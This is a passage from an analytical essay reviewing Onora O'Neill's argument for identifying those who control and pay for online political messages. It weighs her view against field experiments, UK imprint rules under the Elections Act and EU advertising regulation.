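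Risse agrees with O'Neill entirely on this. He recalls the complaint that socialism takes too many evenings, and says that studying declarations of consent would take even more. He thinks "we would be kidding ourselves" to treat better habits of consent as a credible goal.

Refusing consent is no easier. In a 2019 report on privacy, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights observed that people often have to choose between consenting to everything and going without the service, and it questioned how meaningful such consent could be. In September 2025 Meta announced that British users could also choose to pay from £2.99 a month to use Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. Paying would make the woman in Leeds a customer in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't help her understand what she had agreed to before.

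O'Neill's criticism is a stronger objection to relying on consent than to data protection as a whole. Consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, and some duties, such as keeping data secure, apply whatever the user has agreed to. Legislators could also forbid certain uses outright.

O'Neill suggested in 2017 that a law based on confidentiality might work better in the long run, because confidentiality concerns the transfer of data between parties, not the type of data. Such a law would avoid the problem of defining "personal" and would suit a case like Cambridge Analytica. It would do much less about targeted advertising, where the platform keeps the data to itself.

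### Does any of this damage democracy?

O'Neill has acknowledged gaps in her evidence. In July 2018, after serving on a Lords committee on political polling and digital media, she said there was good evidence of platforms distributing content unevenly, but not yet of "the scale, the effects or the effectiveness". Researchers have since run large experiments.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the vote. The experiment covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. One reason may be that most of the presidential advertisements went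 to a party's own supporters, and that requests for money were the most common kind.

O'Neill's example of messages that discouraged black women from voting in 2016 should be tested by measuring turnout among selected groups. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) come close to such a test in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. They studied an $8.9 million campaign against Trump in 2020, which showed advertisements to randomly selected persuadable voters in five battleground states for eight months. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The fall was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups narrowly was.

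These effects are tiny compared with those people claimed for Cambridge Analytica. They aren't quite negligible, because Biden won Arizona that year by about 0.3 points. But a campaign that moves only some of the voters it targets will move the whole electorate by less than that.

The order in which a platform shows ordinary posts may matter more than the advertisements. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles shifted their feelings about that party by just over two points on a 100-point scale. The change was small, though the experiment was also short, and it measured feelings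 rather than votes. The result supports O'Neill's view that the new intermediaries have power over public discussion, but it fits less well with her emphasis on who pays, since a platform can put an angry post at the top without anyone buying an advertisement.

Her main claim is about accountability, and none of these experiments refutes it. She told the Select Committee that her biggest fear was an election or referendum with a decisive result that citizens "do not believe was fairly produced". People have to be able to judge that a vote was fair, she said, and they can't if they don't know who was trying to influence it. A secret campaign would leave them unable to judge this even if it changed no votes.

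But her fear is also a prediction about what people will believe, so evidence can count for or against it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues found that removing the advertisements also had no detectable effect on whether people regarded the election as legitimate. This should reassure her only a little, because Facebook had required American political advertisers since 2018 to verify their identity and state who had paid, so the experiment mostly concerned campaigns that had declared themselves. Researchers would find it much harder to test undeclared campaigns this way, because they can't remove political advertisements that nobody has identified as political.

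## The proposal to identify those who control and pay for messages

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming that he had lost the election. Within two days Facebook and Twitter had shut him out of his accounts. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter, defended the ban but worried about the precedent because it showed how much power one company had over public conversation.

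Chapter 7 of O'Neill's book starts with a section called "A Turning Point?", which, according to the index, covers the Capitol invasion, Trump's use of social media and Dorsey. The next section, "A Profusion of Proposals", covers remedies proposed at the time, which the index lists as including anti-trust measures, digital literacy, fact-checking, data protection and rules for political advertising.

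O'Neill thinks identifying those who control and pay for messages has to come first. Aytac quotes her as writing that "problems cannot be addressed unless those responsible for them can be identified". A court can't fine the sponsor of a dishonest advertisement, for example, if nobody knows who the sponsor is.

The events of January 2021 don't illustrate this well, because everybody knew who Trump was and many of the people who entered the Capitol filmed themselves. QAnon, a conspiracy theory that the index lists a few pages later, is a better example. Its followers believed an anonymous poster called "Q", who claimed to be a government insider, and they had no way to check that claim. But Q didn't gain influence by buying advertisements, and O'Neill's proposal is mainly about people who buy them.

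### Whose anonymity?

O'Neill opposes the anonymity of "those with power to control or fund digital communication". Aytac says she mainly means politicians and corporations that buy finely targeted advertisements, and that she excludes journalists and whistleblowers who expose authoritarian regimes. In her 2019 draft, O'Neill also accepts anonymity where powerful corporations try to prevent reporting, and says investigative journalists may need it to protect themselves and their sources.

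O'Neill told the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies that a citizen speaks in the public square rather than throwing stones from behind a hedge. She thought outsiders who pay for political advertising should have the same rights as citizens, but no right to hide "who paid whom for what". She also objected to treating such secrecy as a matter of privacy, because buying an online campaign is nothing like having medical treatment.

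In her 2013 interview with the King's Review, O'Neill had gone much further, saying that anonymous posting in general "would have to be controlled". One of her examples was a Dublin family who couldn't find out who was sending them emails full of scandalous rumours about themselves. The sender was their son's twelve-year-old friend. She said that people who want reasoned debate don't need anonymity, only "a soupçon of civic courage".

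Even then, O'Neill allowed pseudonyms, provided that somebody could trace the author. She suggested moderated discussions in which the service provider protects people's identities unless they threaten or defame others. She had heard only one serious argument for anonymity, from a woman who blogged as Belle de Jour about working as a London call girl and who said she probably couldn't have written under her own name. O'Neill conceded that some anonymity might be acceptable, but not as a general rule.

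*On Anonymity*, a philosophy blog post from Cardiff University, helps explain why a pseudonym can be acceptable. It argues that people can use a false name to control who knows what about them without becoming unknowable. Somebody who has used the same screen name in a forum for years has a reputation to lose there, even if no other member knows her real name. O'Neill, however, wants a way to trace the real person when there is a legal need.

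Those who control and pay for messages are a better target than the 2013 one. The Dublin child did real damage, but identifying everyone who posts would be a very drastic way to catch him, and his victims could eventually trace him through the service provider. A company that secretly pays to influence thousands of voters has more power than he did and a weaker claim to protection.

### An undeclared advertisement

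An invented example shows what naming the payer would achieve. A property company wants to build on a town's football pitches, and Councillor Shah opposes the plan. Before the local election, the company gives £5,000 to a new group called Parents for Better Schools. The group buys an advertisement telling parents in two wards that Shah "voted against money for your school". The advertisement doesn't say who paid for it.

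| | Knows | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Which account paid, how much, whom the group wanted to reach and which users saw the advertisement | Who gave the group its money, or whether the claim is fair |
| Payer (the group and the company behind it) | Where the money came from, what it is for and how many people the advertisement reached | The names of the parents who saw it |
| Voter | What the advertisement says | Who paid, why the platform chose her and what her neighbours saw |

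If the advertisement had to name the property company, a parent who knows about the football pitches could guess why the company wants Shah to lose. A local reporter could call the company, Shah could reply to it or sue it, and election officials could check its spending. Even parents who never read the label might benefit, because other people could investigate on their behalf.

But naming the company doesn't make the advertisement fair. Shah may have voted against a whole budget, of which the school money was a small part. The platform also keeps its data on the parents and can go on selecting them, and voters in the other wards still don't see the advertisement against Shah.

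The effect of naming a sponsor also depends on which name appears. If the advertisement names only Parents for Better Schools, and not its funders, the voter may trust it more. O'Neill saw part of this problem in 2019, when she told the committee that power lies with whoever is "commissioning" the content, regardless of who writes it. In this case, somebody also has to trace the money beyond the group that commissioned the advertisement.

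She also warned the committee against relying too heavily on transparency, and the warning applies to her own proposal. A company's name is of little use to people if they must click three times to find it or if it belongs to a holding company they don't recognise.

### Aren't the platforms the real problem?

Aytac first objects that the main culprits, a handful of very large companies that sell targeted advertising, are already known. He accepts that their customers' anonymity makes matters worse, but he thinks O'Neill's emphasis on it distracts from the root cause, which is the companies' private, arbitrary and centralised control over public discussion.

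O'Neill's phrase "control or fund" covers the platforms as well as their customers. She told the committee that it was crucial to think about the political power of "the tech companies and their customers". She doubted that anti-trust law would reduce the companies' power, partly because people want large networks and wouldn't flock to an Instagram limited to their own constituency. She was more hopeful that tax reform would.

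O'Neill could add that knowing a company's name doesn't reveal what it is doing. Users can't tell which algorithm showed them a post, and she complained to the committee that the companies regard their algorithms as proprietary. But secrecy about a decision is a different problem from not knowing who made it.

Aytac is right that some reforms can come before identifying the platforms' customers. A government could ban targeted political advertising and enforce the ban against the platforms without knowing who their customers are. So O'Neill goes too far if she means that no reform can begin until they are identified. Her claim is stronger for campaigns that a platform can't easily recognise, such as one that secretly pays popular users to praise a candidate. The platform earns nothing directly from that deal and may not know about it, so regulating such campaigns requires finding out who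 paid.

### Who else needs to hide?

Aytac also objects that O'Neill's exceptions are too narrow. Queer and feminist people use anonymity to avoid hostility in democracies as well as dictatorships, and employees use it because employers sometimes punish them for their political views or private lives. He suggests that anonymity should be limited only for powerful actors, as an exception rather than a general norm.

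O'Neill's stated target already implies something very close to that. A gay teenager who posts under a false name neither controls nor funds digital communication in her sense, so the proposal would not require him to be identified. The objection is much stronger against the view in the 2013 interview, which would have required him to use at least a traceable pseudonym.

Aytac still has some reason to worry. O'Neill tends to present anonymity as needing a special excuse, and she told the committee that encryption "sits ill with democratic process". Her index also has an entry for the accountability of users, as well as the one for customers.

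Money is also an imperfect guide to power. Suppose a nurse pays £15 to promote a post criticising her MP over a hospital closure. Paying makes her a customer, but she has little power, and her employer may run the hospital. The exceptions for whistleblowers and journalists don't cover her because she isn't exposing a secret. Exempting small payments would protect her, but a rich campaigner might then split a large budget into many small payments.

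### Digital imprints in Britain

British law has no such minimum. Since November 2023 the Elections Act 2022 has required paid political advertisements online, including the nurse's, to carry an imprint, much as printed election leaflets do. It must give the name and address of the promoter, meaning whoever causes the material to appear, and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter acts. The imprint must also stay on the advertisement when somebody shares it unaltered.

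Unpaid posts need an imprint only if they come from parties, candidates, elected office-holders or certain registered campaigners. So the nurse could post the same criticism without naming herself if she did not pay for the post. This rule fairly closely follows O'Neill's distinction between paying and merely speaking.

But the Act wouldn't necessarily expose the property company. Parents for Better Schools would have to name itself, but it could leave the company out by saying that it had accepted a donation and was campaigning on its own behalf. The imprint also doesn't have to state the price, which O'Neill had told the committee she wanted to see.

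Compliance has been poor. According to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026), researchers who studied the 2024 general election found some kind of imprint on 68.9 per cent of the material that needed one. Only 5.7 per cent had an imprint that was visible, legible and part of the material itself. The second figure slightly understates compliance, because the Act allows a link where including the imprint isn't reasonably practicable. But 37.7 per cent of the imprints were illegible, mostly because the text was tiny.

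The briefing also describes research on advertisements that look non-partisan but make partisan claims. These can be more persuasive than openly partisan ones because viewers don't realise they should be on their guard. Their advantage is smaller over advertisements with an imprint than over those with a party logo, which suggests that an imprint is a weaker warning than a logo.

The UK government now wants to extend the rules through the Representation of the People Bill. Its *Imprints* (2026) explains that unregistered campaign groups would need imprints on unpaid posts too, while individuals would stay exempt. The Electoral Commission, which now shares enforcement with the police, would become the main enforcer. O'Neill told the committee in 2019 that the Commission's powers were inadequate.

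The Bill was still before the Lords in late November 2026, when Spotlight on Corruption's *Loose ends* (2026) counted almost 300 government amendments. The Commission's chief executive welcomed the Bill but wanted stronger rules on political finance, under which the property company's donation would come to light.

*Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* (UK Parliament), which the Lords had not yet considered, follows Aytac's approach. It would extend the ban on political advertising on television and radio to services such as YouTube. Ofcom would enforce the ban against the service, whoever the advertiser was. It would be hard to decide what counts as political. In 2019 a member of O'Neill's committee imagined a supermarket praising European cheeses during a Brexit referendum, and O'Neill agreed that nobody had a secure definition.

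### The European rules and the platforms' exit

The European Union went further than Britain. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that an advertisement's transparency notice must name the sponsor and anyone who controls the sponsor or pays for the advertisement. It must also state the sums spent, whether the money is public or private, and whether it comes from inside or outside the EU. Such a notice would be more likely to expose the property company. A pilot version of a public repository for the notices opened on 12 October 2026, but using it is voluntary.

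By then Meta and Google, the two largest sellers, had left the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes the decision to "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Meta stopped delivering such advertisements in the EU on 6 October 2025.

This doesn't show that platforms will never accept a duty to name payers, because the regulation also restricts targeting. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by the campaign group Who Targets Me, argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the rules had covered only transparency and advertiser verification. There is some support for this in Britain, where Meta and Google kept selling political advertisements during the 2024 election under a rule that required only imprints.

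Who Targets Me also argues that the exit probably helped the far-right AfD in the September 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany. Before the 2025 federal election, the AfD had accounted for only 2.75 per cent of political advertising spending on the major platforms, so its rivals had more to lose. The figures do not show that the advertisements won votes, and the experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election gives little reason to think they did.

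The group is more convincing when it points out that recommendation algorithms and political influencers still reach millions of people, while advertisements whose buyers the platforms had verified have largely gone. The law was meant to show voters who was paying for messages, but it has reduced the number of messages they see that identify a payer.

The advertisements have not disappeared completely either. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that Irish politicians were still advertising on Meta in September, and that the company rejects such advertisements when somebody points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) found systemic failures to enforce the rules during Hungary's election in April. Such a ban also gives dishonest campaigners a new reason not to declare their advertisements as political.

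Dachwitz's German commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026) argues that Meta and Google were acting out of calculation when they banned political advertising, since they could have obeyed the rules. He wants politicians to stop discussing when they can advertise again and ask how to make social media more democratic. This is close to Aytac's first objection, and the companies' withdrawal is the best evidence for it so far. The EU made a rule about identifying who pays for political advertising, but two companies whose identities were already known could largely decide whether anyone could pay for it at all.

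The rules may still change. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a 4 November meeting to review early experience with the regulation and make compliance easier.

### The reviewers' verdicts

The reviewers liked the book but disagreed about how new it was. Risse writes that it "does a terrific job taking stock" and is a joy to read, though it doesn't offer much that is new to people already involved in these debates. Aytac calls it "an important and original contribution". Both can be right if the original part is O'Neill's account of accessibility and assessability, which Aytac admires, rather than her remedy, which he mostly criticises.

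Śliwak is the most enthusiastic, ranking the book among the most important works on the ethics of communication in this century. That seems generous for a short book that leaves the details of its main proposal to others. When he discusses anonymity, he complains about people who troll, insult and mislead others with impunity, so his concern is closer to O'Neill's in 2013 than to her stated target in the book.

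O'Neill leaves out deepfakes, as Risse complains, and they show a limit of her proposal. If Parents for Better Schools had used a fabricated video of Shah promising to close the school, a full and legible imprint would have told parents who was responsible for the video, but not that it was fake. Full Fact's *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy* asks for stronger rules on political deepfakes as well as a public library of political advertisements. A company that has signed its advertisement has more to lose by faking one, but a forger can avoid buying an advertisement by posting the video for free and leaving other people to share it.
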